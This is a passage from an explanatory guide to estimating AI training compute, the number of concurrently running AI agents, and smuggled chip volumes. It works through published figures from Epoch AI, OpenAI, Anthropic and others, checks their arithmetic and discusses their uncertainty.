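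Evidence about hardware avoids the question of size. The calculation is the one that gave 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP for ImageGPT: chip-time, multiplied by peak speed and utilisation. A much newer case is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reported that the company trained it on 100,000 GPUs at its Abilene site in Texas for 90 to 120 days. If these were GB200s, each had a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. With the middle of the reported duration and a utilisation of 40%:

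100,000 chips × 105 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 ≈ 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The estimate ranges from 6 × 10²⁶ for 90 days at 30% utilisation to 1.3 × 10²⁷ for 120 days at 50%. Two unknowns could move it outside that range. Training with 8-bit numbers would double the peak speed. Reinforcement learning would lower the utilisation, because the model generates its own attempts for much of that stage. If half of the chip-time went to reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, the total would be under 6 × 10²⁶ even with middle values for everything else.

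The number of chips is plausible for the site. At 2,090 watts each, 100,000 GB200s need about 209 megawatts of IT power, which is about the capacity of two Abilene buildings at Epoch AI's estimate of 105 megawatts each. The timing is harder to check. *GPT-6*, a page on the website lifearchitect.ai, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying on 12 March 2026 that the company was training a model at Abilene "right now". The page identifies the model as GPT-6, but Altman may have meant GPT-5.5, which was publicly available by April.

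Infobae also gave a cost of $500 million to $1 billion, but this range is the same chip-time multiplied by a price, so it adds no independent support. At $2.50 per chip-hour, 100,000 chips cost $540 million for 90 days, and at $3.50 they cost just over $1 billion for 120 days.

A cost figure from the developer is evidence of compute because dividing it by a rental price gives chip-time. Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" and didn't count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model. Willison (2025) quoted the note Mollick then added to an article he had published that covered the model. At $2.50 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, $20 million pays for about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and $60 million for about 3.4 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI estimated between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the model, so the top of its range matches the limit in Anthropic's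 statement.

Some developers disclose a model's training compute only by comparison with another model. Inflection AI wrote that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of the compute of GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would put Inflection-2.5 at 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But Inflection AI had reported 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the older and weaker Inflection-2, so Epoch AI raised its figure for Inflection-2.5 to match. Any error in the GPT-4 estimate carries over into figures derived from it, and Inflection AI may have based its 40% on a different estimate.

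### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

When a developer has disclosed nothing useful about size, data, hardware or cost, an estimator can start from the model's performance. Models trained with more compute generally score higher on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute it knows. It then uses the curve to convert another model's score into an estimate of compute. Epoch AI takes the median of these estimates across all available benchmarks and combines it with any evidence about the developer's hardware. A benchmark is of little use when the model gets nearly everything right, because the curve is almost flat there and a small change in score implies a large change in compute.

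To test the method, Epoch AI left out models whose compute it knew and estimated them from their scores:

| Model left out | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate from scores (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 times too low |

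The average error was a factor of 2.2, and 90% of the errors were between factors of 1.1 and 5.0. That is respectable for a method that uses no information about the training run. But the models in the table are all open-weight, and Epoch AI needed the method for closed ones. The error for closed models could be larger, and nobody can measure it without the undisclosed figures.

The method assumes that a given amount of compute produces about the same performance in every model, but this stops being true as training methods improve. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how fast the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls, ranging from about 3 to 4 times a year. At those rates, curves fitted to models two years older than the target would give an estimate 8 to 16 times too high. Epoch AI therefore fitted its curves only to models at least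 as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It also declined to estimate Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro this way, because the model came out later than the others and the result would probably have been too high.

Reinforcement learning changed the relationship between compute and performance more suddenly. From about September 2024, developers used it to train *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that these techniques let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute, though it calls the figure rough. Curves fitted to older models would then overestimate a reasoning model's compute by a factor of about ten. Epoch AI doesn't use the method on reasoning models, which include most of today's leading systems.

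Benchmark scores can also lead to underestimates. An estimate based on scores put GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI later used a figure of around $200 million for the model's pre-training, which would buy about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP at $2.50 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, nearly twice the earlier estimate. The score-based estimate may have been low because GPT-4.5 performed poorly for the amount of compute used to train it.

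Estimates from benchmark scores are also useless for studying how performance depends on compute, because Epoch AI makes them by assuming a relationship between the two. A researcher who plots scores against these estimates finds the assumed relationship. Epoch AI records which method produced each figure so that researchers can exclude these estimates.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) examines how much of AI progress comes from larger training runs. It uses estimates from lifearchitect.ai for the parameter and token counts of large closed models. Because such estimates can distort the results, the paper repeats the analysis without them, and scaling remains the main source of progress among the leading models.

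Good compute figures alone would not settle the question. Costa found only seven systems with both a training-compute figure and a measurement from METR, which tests how long a task AI systems can complete. Costa points out that a smooth line through these seven points can't show whether compute, better algorithms or better data caused the improvement.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI had used roughly 100 times more compute for each numbered generation of GPT, so many people expected GPT-5 to be the company's largest training run. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) says the model was trained on Microsoft's Azure supercomputers. That identifies a supplier, but estimating the compute requires the type and number of chips and the length of the run.

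Epoch AI argued, mostly from costs and deadlines, that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier. If GPT-4.5 took about $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, new post-training techniques could match its performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. OpenAI could have applied these techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have needed more experiments and more training data, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, particularly in coding. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI had instead pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model.

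The limit on OpenAI's chip supply makes the alternative look unlikely. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculated that continuing the old trend would have required 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training. At 40% utilisation, that would occupy about 325,000 H100s for three months. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 384,000 H100s at the end of 2024 and perhaps 800,000 by the middle of 2025, some of which it needed for serving customers and running experiments. A run of that size was therefore just about possible but would have used a large part of the fleet. The limit doesn't rule out a run slightly larger than GPT-4.5's, so the ranking still depends on the argument about post-training.

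In November 2026 OpenAI released the pre-training loss of its models, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that GPT-5.2's loss was close to that of GPT-4, which was almost three years older, while GPT-4.5's was close to that of the much newer GPT-5.5. If GPT-5 resembled GPT-5.2, its pre-training was weaker than GPT-4.5's, as Epoch AI had argued. These figures can't show how much compute a model used, because better data and algorithms reduce the loss without extra compute, and the loss leaves out the compute used in post-training. OpenAI also measured the loss on a limited set of text, and losses aren't strictly comparable between models that split text into tokens differently.

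If GPT-6 Astra used 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP and GPT-4.5 used about 1.1 × 10²⁶, the newer model used roughly eight times as much. That would fit Epoch AI's expectation that the reversal would be temporary.

### Research budgets and final runs

Epoch AI also thought that developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development (R&D) rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. An estimator who inferred the size of the final training run from that budget would have wrongly concluded that the run was larger for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

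Companies seldom disclose both figures, but two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, came close when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Their filings gave their R&D compute spending, and they had published most of their models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the operations in each final run and converted them into dollars:

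cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

They assumed a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. To allow for the time between training a model and releasing it, they compared each spending period with the models released one quarter later.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
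|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and models the companies never released. Converting OpenAI's whole budget into training compute would therefore overstate the compute used in its final runs about tenfold. The error would be even larger for any one model, because each share covers all the models a company released in the period.

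The shares are rough estimates. MiniMax's depends heavily on the cost of training a video model called Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu could only narrow to between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. Z.ai's share is probably too high, because its filing didn't separately report the cost of R&D hardware that the company owned. The article also gives two ranges for utilisation during reinforcement learning, 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. Their geometric midpoints differ by about a factor of three, and so would the estimated cost of that stage.

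In each round of the simulation, Denain and Wu drew a single utilisation and a single price and applied them to every model, because they judged that both depend mostly on market conditions. This approach is worth copying, since drawing them separately for each model would have let the errors cancel and made the range too narrow.

These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of operations, because utilisation is lower in research work. Even so, three companies of very different sizes all spent less than a quarter of their R&D compute budgets on final runs, so that range is a reasonable starting point for a company that discloses only its budget.

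### Epoch AI's confidence grades

Epoch AI gives each entry in its database one of three grades. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, each grade has represented a 90% range since June 2024.

| Grade | 90% range | Evidence that earns it |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | ×3 either way | The developer reported the value or everything needed to calculate it, or the only gap is a utilisation that normally lies between 30% and 50% |
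| Likely | ×10 either way | A further detail is missing, such as the number format |
| Speculative | ×31 either way | The chips and training time are themselves guesses within a credible range |

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* adds that some developers' statements, such as "months" of training or "trillions" of data points, are too vague for a good grade.

The grades describe the kind of evidence better than they describe any one model. The guide's example of a Speculative estimate is the one for GPT-4, which depends on second-hand reports about hardware and duration. In its list of the largest models, Epoch AI labels the same estimate "Low-precision", which is one step better than Speculative. A factor of 31 either way from 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP would give a range of about 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and few people would give either extreme a 5% chance.

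The evidence for GPT-6 Astra is of the same kind, so the guide's rule would also make it Speculative, with an upper end of about 2.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Reaching that in 105 days at 40% utilisation would take about 7.8 million H100e, more than four times OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025. An estimator who has a limit based on fleet size should use it instead of the standard range.

A grade can also overstate the uncertainty in a compute figure. Each entry has one grade for compute, parameters and dataset size together, based on the least certain of the three. If a developer discloses its compute exactly but is vague about the size of its dataset, the entry may still carry a range of ×10.

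## Estimating how many AI agents are running

A company that has trained a model can run as many copies of it as its chips allow. Published counts of AI agents range from thousands to billions, mostly because they measure different things. An estimator has to work out what a count measures before converting it into another quantity.

### What the figures count

| Count | What it measures | Example |
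|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Agents that a stock of chips could run at once if it did nothing else | 1.9 billion, on chips made from 2025 to 2027 |
| Concurrent agents | Agents running at the same moment | 30,000 on one platform at Anthropic, August 2026 |
| Agent-hours | Total running time of all agents over a period | 24.8 per researcher per workday at OpenAI, August 2026 |
| Registered agents | Accounts that somebody has created | 1.5 million on the website Moltbook, early 2026 |
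| Human-worker equivalents | People it would take to do the same work | 7 million at OpenAI, 2025 |

Agent-hours convert into concurrent agents by simple division:

average concurrent agents = agent-hours in a period ÷ hours in the period

If a company starts a million agents a day and each runs for five minutes, they run for about 83,000 hours in total. Dividing by the 24 hours in a day gives an average of roughly 3,500 agents running at once. The number at the busiest time of day may be several times higher.

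The other conversions require guesses. To convert capacity to running agents, the estimator has to guess what share of the hardware runs agents. Converting from registered agents requires a guess about what share are active, and the conversion for worker equivalents requires a guess about how much work an agent does in an hour.

The hours people spend using a tool can differ from the agent-hours they generate. Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week using it. An hour of use generates four agent-hours if the user keeps four sessions running throughout, but much less than one if the user spends most of the hour reading what a single session wrote.

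### From tokens to workers

In 2025, Epoch AI made what it called a speculative back-of-the-envelope estimate of how many "digital workers" OpenAI had the hardware to deploy. It first estimated, in two ways, how many tokens OpenAI's models generated each day, using GPT-5 as a stand-in for those models.

One way started from chips. Epoch AI put OpenAI's fleet at about 1.1 million H100e at the time and assumed that 44% of it, or 480,000, was running models for users. It assumed a utilisation of 5% to 30%, much lower than in training. With the geometric mean of that range, about 12%, and the H100's 8-bit speed:

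480,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 86,400 seconds × 0.12 ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP per day

Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 used 50 to 300 billion parameters for each token, which means 100 to 600 billion operations. Dividing the total operations per day by the operations per token gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

The other way started from usage. ChatGPT handled 2.627 billion messages a day in June 2025, 5.8 times as many as a year earlier, so at the same growth rate it would have reached about 4 billion by September. Epoch AI assumed 4,000 tokens per message and added a quarter for customers who use the models through OpenAI's programming interface (API):

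4 billion × 4,000 × 1.25 = 20 trillion tokens per day

A mixture of the two estimates had a median of 19 trillion tokens. Their agreement is only somewhat reassuring. The chip figures and message counts came from different evidence, but the chip estimate was so wide that almost any usage estimate would have agreed with it. The usage estimate also depends on an assumed message length, and at 1,000 tokens per message it would have been 5 trillion.

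Epoch AI also compared the result with Google, whose models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025. Epoch AI converted this to 35 trillion a day, although dividing by 31 days gives about 32 trillion. Google's count may include text the models read as well as text they wrote, so it supports little more than the result's order of magnitude.

Epoch AI then estimated how many tokens equal one person's working day, again using two methods. One uses the speed at which people think, around 380 words a minute, which over eight hours comes to about 182,000 words, or 240,000 tokens. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens equal a day's work by about 80 million people.

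The other method used the software tasks METR uses to test AI systems. GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, so an eight-hour day corresponds to 800,000 to 8 million tokens. This gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% range of 400,000 to around 300 million.

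Most of that width comes from the tokens-per-worker conversion. The upper end is 750 times the lower end, so the range extends by a factor of about 27 on either side of its geometric midpoint. If 10 to 100 trillion is a 90% range for daily tokens (a factor of 3.2 either way), and the errors are independent and lognormal, the conversion contributes a factor of about 22. Knowing OpenAI's exact token count would therefore reduce the overall factor only from 27 to 22, while knowing how many tokens make a working day would reduce it to 3.2.

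There is probably no single answer to how many tokens equal a person's work, because the number depends on the task. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking would amount to. On METR's tasks, it used several times more. An estimate for one kind of work, based on token counts measured on that work, would have a much narrower range than an estimate for workers in general.

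Epoch AI compared its 7 million with an older method, which divides the available compute by the compute of a human brain. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on how many human-level AI systems the world could run at first, uses the same kind of division, with the compute needed to run one such system as the divisor. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second:

10²⁵ FLOP per day ÷ (10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 116,000

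Epoch AI rounded this to 100,000 and described it as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but by its own numbers the gap is about 70 times. Part of that gap arises because the calculation runs each brain for 24 hours a day, while a digital worker does an eight-hour shift. With eight-hour shifts for both, the brain-based count rises to about 350,000 and the gap falls to about 20 times. That count is still slightly below the low end of Epoch AI's range, although the brain's speed is very uncertain.

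The 7 million figure is also not a count of agents. The same 19 trillion tokens a day come to 220 million a second. If each session generates 50 to 100 tokens per second, between 2.2 and 4.4 million sessions were active at any moment. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, four-fifths of the tokens were ChatGPT replies, few of which would count as the work of agents.

Token use has since changed considerably, at least inside the companies. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the coding agent Codex accounted for 99.8% of the tokens OpenAI staff generated each week. Estimating that workforce's token use from the length of chatbot messages would give a count that is far too low.

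Worker equivalents can also mislead when the number is large. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that running more agents in parallel solves many problems faster, but that the gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop. If so, 7 million worker equivalents might match 7 million people at answering separate support tickets but fall far short of them on a single research problem. However, 7 million people working on one problem would also hinder each other.

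### From memory chips to agents

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, avoided tokens altogether. Their article summarises a longer Epoch AI report that estimates how many agents the world's new chips could run. They define an agent as one continuously running session of a model like those behind Claude Code or Codex, and calculate:

concurrent agents = number of chips × agents per chip

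Li and Bye estimated the number of chips from projected 2025–2027 shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to an AI processor. Its supply limits how many AI chips the industry can make. Memory is also a better guide than peak speed to how many agents a chip can serve. They converted the memory into an equivalent number of GB300s, a recent Nvidia chip.

Even the figures for past memory shipments are partly estimated. Epoch AI calculates shipped memory bandwidth by multiplying each chip's sales by its specifications, but Nvidia's accounts combine the H100 with the H200, which has over 40% more bandwidth. Epoch AI modelled the shift from one to the other by fitting a curve to six public data points. The figures for 2027 also depend on factories meeting their plans.

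Evidence on agents per chip comes from a benchmark called AA-AgentPerf. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes how the firm replays recorded coding sessions, in which a model reasons, uses tools and reads the results, and keeps every simulated agent active for the whole test. The score is the number of agents a system can serve at once while it still meets set requirements for speed. Nvidia published results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* lists them:

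| | GB300 | H200 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit speed | about 2.5 H100e | 1 H100e | 2.5 |
| Concurrent agents per chip | 57.5 | 1.4 | 41 |
| Concurrent agents per megawatt | 61,400 | 2,600 | 24 |

A GB300 counts as two and a half H200s in H100e but served 41 times as many agents. The gap would probably be smaller with looser speed requirements, because the H200 could then serve more users at once. Still, an estimator can't multiply a company's H100e by one standard number of agents, because two fleets with the same total could differ by a factor of ten or more in the agents they can serve, depending on how old the chips are.

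The benchmark's per-megawatt figures also need care, because they must be based on a narrower measure than IT power. Dividing 61,400 agents per megawatt by 57.5 agents per chip gives 1,068 chips per megawatt, or about 940 watts per chip, but Epoch AI allows 2,090 watts of IT power for the slightly older GB200. For a site with 100 megawatts of IT power, multiplying by 61,400 gives 6.1 million agents. Converting the megawatts to chips first, at 2,090 watts each, gives about 2.8 million.

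Li and Bye applied benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro to the projected hardware and got about 1.9 billion concurrent agents. If they used the figure of 57.5 agents per chip, the hardware would be about 33 million GB300s, or about 84 million H100e, which is more than four times the total sold by the end of 2025.

For today's most capable models, the article mainly estimates working hours, finding that agents running nonstop would work as many hours a week as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. An agent runs 168 hours a week and a full-time employee works about 40, so each agent counts as 4.2 employees, which implies 33 to 167 million agents. That is only one to five agents for each of the 33 million chips. The choice of model therefore changes the estimate by a factor of 11 to 57, probably far more than any plausible error in the number of chips.

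Multiplying by 4.2 is arithmetically correct, but it compares the hours an agent runs with the hours a person works. Li and Bye note that agents can work much faster than people and that the quality of their work varies. The 700 million figure therefore doesn't measure the number of agents or the number of jobs.

All these figures are capacities. They assume that every chip made over the three years is installed and running agents, with none used for training, experiments or ordinary chat. Li and Bye mention that data-centre construction could delay the hardware, and they say they are unsure whether there will be enough demand for it.

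Revenue figures give a rough idea of how far deployment could fall short of what the hardware could support. If only 20% of the compute served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue would reach roughly $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it kept growing fivefold each year. That would pay for only 19% to 38% of the compute set aside for customers, or about 4% to 8% of all the hardware. More agents could be running than this suggests, because falling prices would let customers run more of them for the same money, and companies will also run many for themselves.

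### Anthropic's 30,000 agents

Two companies have disclosed how much they use agents internally. Anthropic said its main internal platform had about 30,000 agents running at once in August, working on research and engineering (Aditya Soni, Reuters, 17 September 2026). It also said it screens every action before the agent carries it out, and that in August it screened more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000.

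These numbers allow a simple check. August has 31 days, so:

30,000 agents × 31 days × 86,400 seconds per day ÷ 1 billion actions ≈ 80 seconds per action

The total was over a billion actions, so each agent would have taken one every 80 seconds on average, or slightly more often. This is plausible because a coding agent can open a file in a few seconds, but running tests or waiting for an experiment can take many minutes. An average of half a second or half a day would have meant that one of the figures was wrong or that they described different things.

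The check has limits. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the 30,000 figure for Anthropic's "most-used internal platform", while the billion may include agents on other platforms. If half the actions came from elsewhere, the interval on the main platform would be 160 seconds. A screened "decision" may also cover more than one action. Both figures come from the same announcement, so their agreement shows that they are consistent but does not independently confirm them.

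The check also can't show how many of the 30,000 were busy. If a working agent acts every 20 seconds, about 7,500 agents working nonstop would produce a billion actions in a month. The other 22,500 could have been open sessions waiting for a program to finish or for a person to reply. Waiting sessions add little to the load on the chips, but they matter when judging whether people can supervise the agents, because any of them may act next.

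The disclosure also shows how far a company's capacity can exceed its internal use. Anthropic had perhaps 1.7 million H100e by the middle of 2026. At 2.5 H100e per GB300 and one to five frontier agents per GB300, that fleet could run roughly 0.7 to 3.4 million agents. The 30,000 internal agents would occupy 1% to 4% of it. The conversion is rough because much of the fleet consists of Amazon and Google chips, and because some of the capacity not running internal agents was used for training and customers' own agents. But an outsider who knew only the chip count and guessed that a tenth of the fleet ran internal agents would have overestimated their number by a factor of two to eleven.

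### OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, gave a ratio instead of a count of agents. As of mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, with a workday defined as eight hours. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 agent-hours per human workday and stresses that the figure measures running time, so it doesn't mean that agents did three people's work.

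Each researcher's 24.8 agent-hours per working day are equivalent to about one agent running around the clock. If researchers work five days out of seven, the average over the whole week is about 0.74 agents per researcher.

Turning this into a number of agents requires the number of researchers, which OpenAI didn't give. Epoch AI guessed in 2025 that all the leading AI developers together had around 10,000 employees. OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. If there were 2,000 of them, an average of about 1,500 agents would be running at once, a twentieth of Anthropic's figure.

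Such a large real difference between two similar companies would be surprising, and their different definitions could explain much of the gap between their figures. The table shows how each difference in definition would change OpenAI's figure, under assumptions that are reasonable but not backed by any disclosure.

| Difference | Assumption | Effect on OpenAI's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic may have counted agents at busy times | Twice as many run in working hours as on average | ×2 |
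| Anthropic may have counted open sessions, while OpenAI measured running time | Agents spend three-quarters of the time waiting | ×4 |
| Anthropic included engineering work, OpenAI only its research organisation | Twice as many people | ×2 |
| All three | | ×16 |

Multiplying 1,500 by 16 gives 24,000, close to 30,000. However, someone trying to explain the gap chose the three factors, and smaller ones are just as defensible. If each were 1.5, OpenAI's figure would rise only to about 5,000, and Anthropic would still have six times as many agents. OpenAI's running time may also include waiting, which would make the second factor smaller. With 4,000 researchers, the original gap would be 10 times instead of 20, so the headcount matters as much as any of the factors.

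Subagents, which are agents that another agent starts, add further uncertainty. OpenAI says its figures for how many agents a researcher runs at once include subagents. It doesn't say so for the 3.1 figure, although eWeek reports that they count there too. The reports of Anthropic's announcement don't say whether the 30,000 includes them. Both companies also left out some usage, since OpenAI's data cover "most, but not all" usage and Anthropic described a single platform. The comparison therefore can't establish which company ran more agents per employee, and an estimator who needs a figure for both should give each a separate range.

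OpenAI updated its figures in November. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day in October, 11 times as many as in May. The earlier figure of 3.1 was per day of human work, which is 2.2 per calendar day on a five-day week, so use grew about 2.6 times in roughly two months. Dividing 5.7 by 3.1 directly would understate that growth as 1.8 times.

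The October figure equals 45.6 agent-hours per researcher per day, or 1.9 agents per researcher running around the clock. With 2,000 researchers, there would be about 3,800 agents. If the headcount is uncertain by a factor of two either way and the number of agents per researcher by a factor of 1.2, the 90% range is about 1,900 to 7,800 agents, and nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the headcount.

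The same update shows how much peaks differ from averages. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once by mid-October, and over 10% were running at least 16. OpenAI had said in September that such figures are daily peaks. Counting only these minimums, and zero for everyone else, the individual peaks would average 3.9 agents per researcher, twice the round-the-clock figure. The organisation's peak could be lower than the sum of the individual peaks, because researchers don't all peak at the same time.

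A few people account for much of the use. In OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. If spending follows a lognormal distribution, these figures imply a mean of about $11,000, so multiplying the median by the number of researchers would capture only about a fifth of total spending.

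Running time is also a poor measure of finished work. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. An agent that runs for an hour adds the same amount to the 5.7 agent-workdays whether it succeeds or fails. An agent may also finish in ten minutes what takes a person three hours, which adds very little to the total. Without knowing how long successful runs take, an outsider can't say whether 5.7 agent-workdays are worth more or less than 5.7 days of human work.

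Counts from single projects may reflect a short peak rather than average use. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* cites OpenAI's September announcement that 10,000 agents had worked together to solve a famous maths problem in a few days. If all of them ran for three days, they used 720,000 agent-hours, equivalent to 1,000 agents running for a month. Such a project could have multiplied the number of agents in the research organisation several times for a few days while barely changing the quarterly average. People who set limits on a company's agents or plan how to monitor them therefore need to know the peak as well as the average.

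### Public traces and registered agents

Outsiders can also look for traces that agents leave in public. For example, coding agents often mark the commits (saved changes to code) they make. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reported that Claude Code was making 2.6 million public commits a week on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, or 4.5% of all public commits there.

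Claude Code's 2.6 million public GitHub commits a week show that the tool is in heavy use, but they are hard to convert into a number of agents. If a running agent makes one commit an hour, they imply about 15,500 agents running at once. At one commit every ten minutes, they imply about 2,600. Most code on GitHub is private, and the site was handling 275 million commits a week in total. If Claude Code made the same 4.5% share of all commits, the estimate at one commit an hour would be about 74,000. The estimates differ by a factor of almost 30 depending on the assumed commit rate and Claude Code's share of private commits, and they all omit agents that do anything other than write code on GitHub.

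Correct numbers can also change meaning as people repeat them. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) traces a widely shared post claiming that 80% of the company's engineers had "moved to agents". The original figure was that Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May. The number of engineers using agents can't be inferred from that share. A few people running many agents could produce most of a company's code, or every engineer could use agents for some of it.

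Registrations are the weakest evidence of how many agents are running. Many people inferred a large population of agents from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026 and showed about 1.5 million registered agents within days. The security company Wiz then found the site's database exposed on the internet, with only about 17,000 human owners listed, or one for every 88 agents. The site did not limit how many agents a person could register, so a short program could create thousands of accounts, and it had no way to check that an account belonged to an AI.

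The number of owners isn't a count of agents either, since one person can run several. If all 1.5 million accounts had belonged to real agents, and each had run for one minute every four hours to read and post, only about 6,000 would have been running at any moment.

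## Estimating a quantity that someone is concealing

An AI company that keeps its compute private still files accounts, uses electricity and puts up buildings that satellites can photograph. But people who obtain chips illegally try to leave no evidence, so outsiders learn mostly about the operations that get caught. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and researchers have tried to estimate how many arrived anyway.

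### From known cases to a total

Confirmed cases set a floor. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went to Hong Kong and China through other countries between 2023 and 2025. The group wrote that its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume, but a list of known cases can't show by how much. That depends on the detection rate, the share of all smuggled chips that come to light:

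total = chips in known cases × share of them that really arrived ÷ detection rate

Suppose known cases cover 1,000 chips, of which 800 arrived. The total number that arrived is 3,200 if the detection rate is 25%, 8,000 if it is 10% and 1,000 if it is 80%. An estimator who thinks 10% and 80% equally likely should average the two totals, which gives 4,500 chips. Using the average rate of 45% gives only about 1,800, which is too low because a low rate raises the total far more than a high rate lowers it.

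The detection rate has to be the share of chips found, not the share of operations. If investigators catch most large operations and few small ones, they may find 10% of the operations but half of the chips. The most recent period also always appears to have less activity than it really had, because prosecutors can take a year or more to make a case public.

Trends in the number of cases are also hard to interpret. Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that customs officers seized 30 servers in October 2026 and 72 in June. Malaysia began requiring permits for such exports only the year before, so the seizures could reflect more smuggling or more inspection. The seized servers also don't add to China's compute, because they never got there.

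### Serial numbers on German tanks

Captured items sometimes carry information about the ones that nobody captured. In early 1943, analysts at the American embassy in London began to estimate German arms production from the serial numbers on captured equipment. If a factory numbers its products from 1 to N, and somebody finds k of them at random, the highest number found, m, gives an estimate of the total:

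N ≈ m + m/k − 1

Numbers found at random should be spread fairly evenly, so the gap above the highest one should be about as large as the average gap below it. Scientific American's *How math helped the Allies win World War II* gives an example with 15 captured tanks, the highest numbered 242. Dividing 242 by 15 gives about 16, so the estimate is 242 + 16 − 1 = 257. The true total in the example is 271.

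The chance that all k numbers fall within the lowest fraction p of the series is roughly pᵏ, so a 95% upper limit on the total is m × 20^(1/k), or about 295 tanks here. If only one tank had been observed, numbered 242, the estimate would be 483 and the upper limit would be over 4,800.

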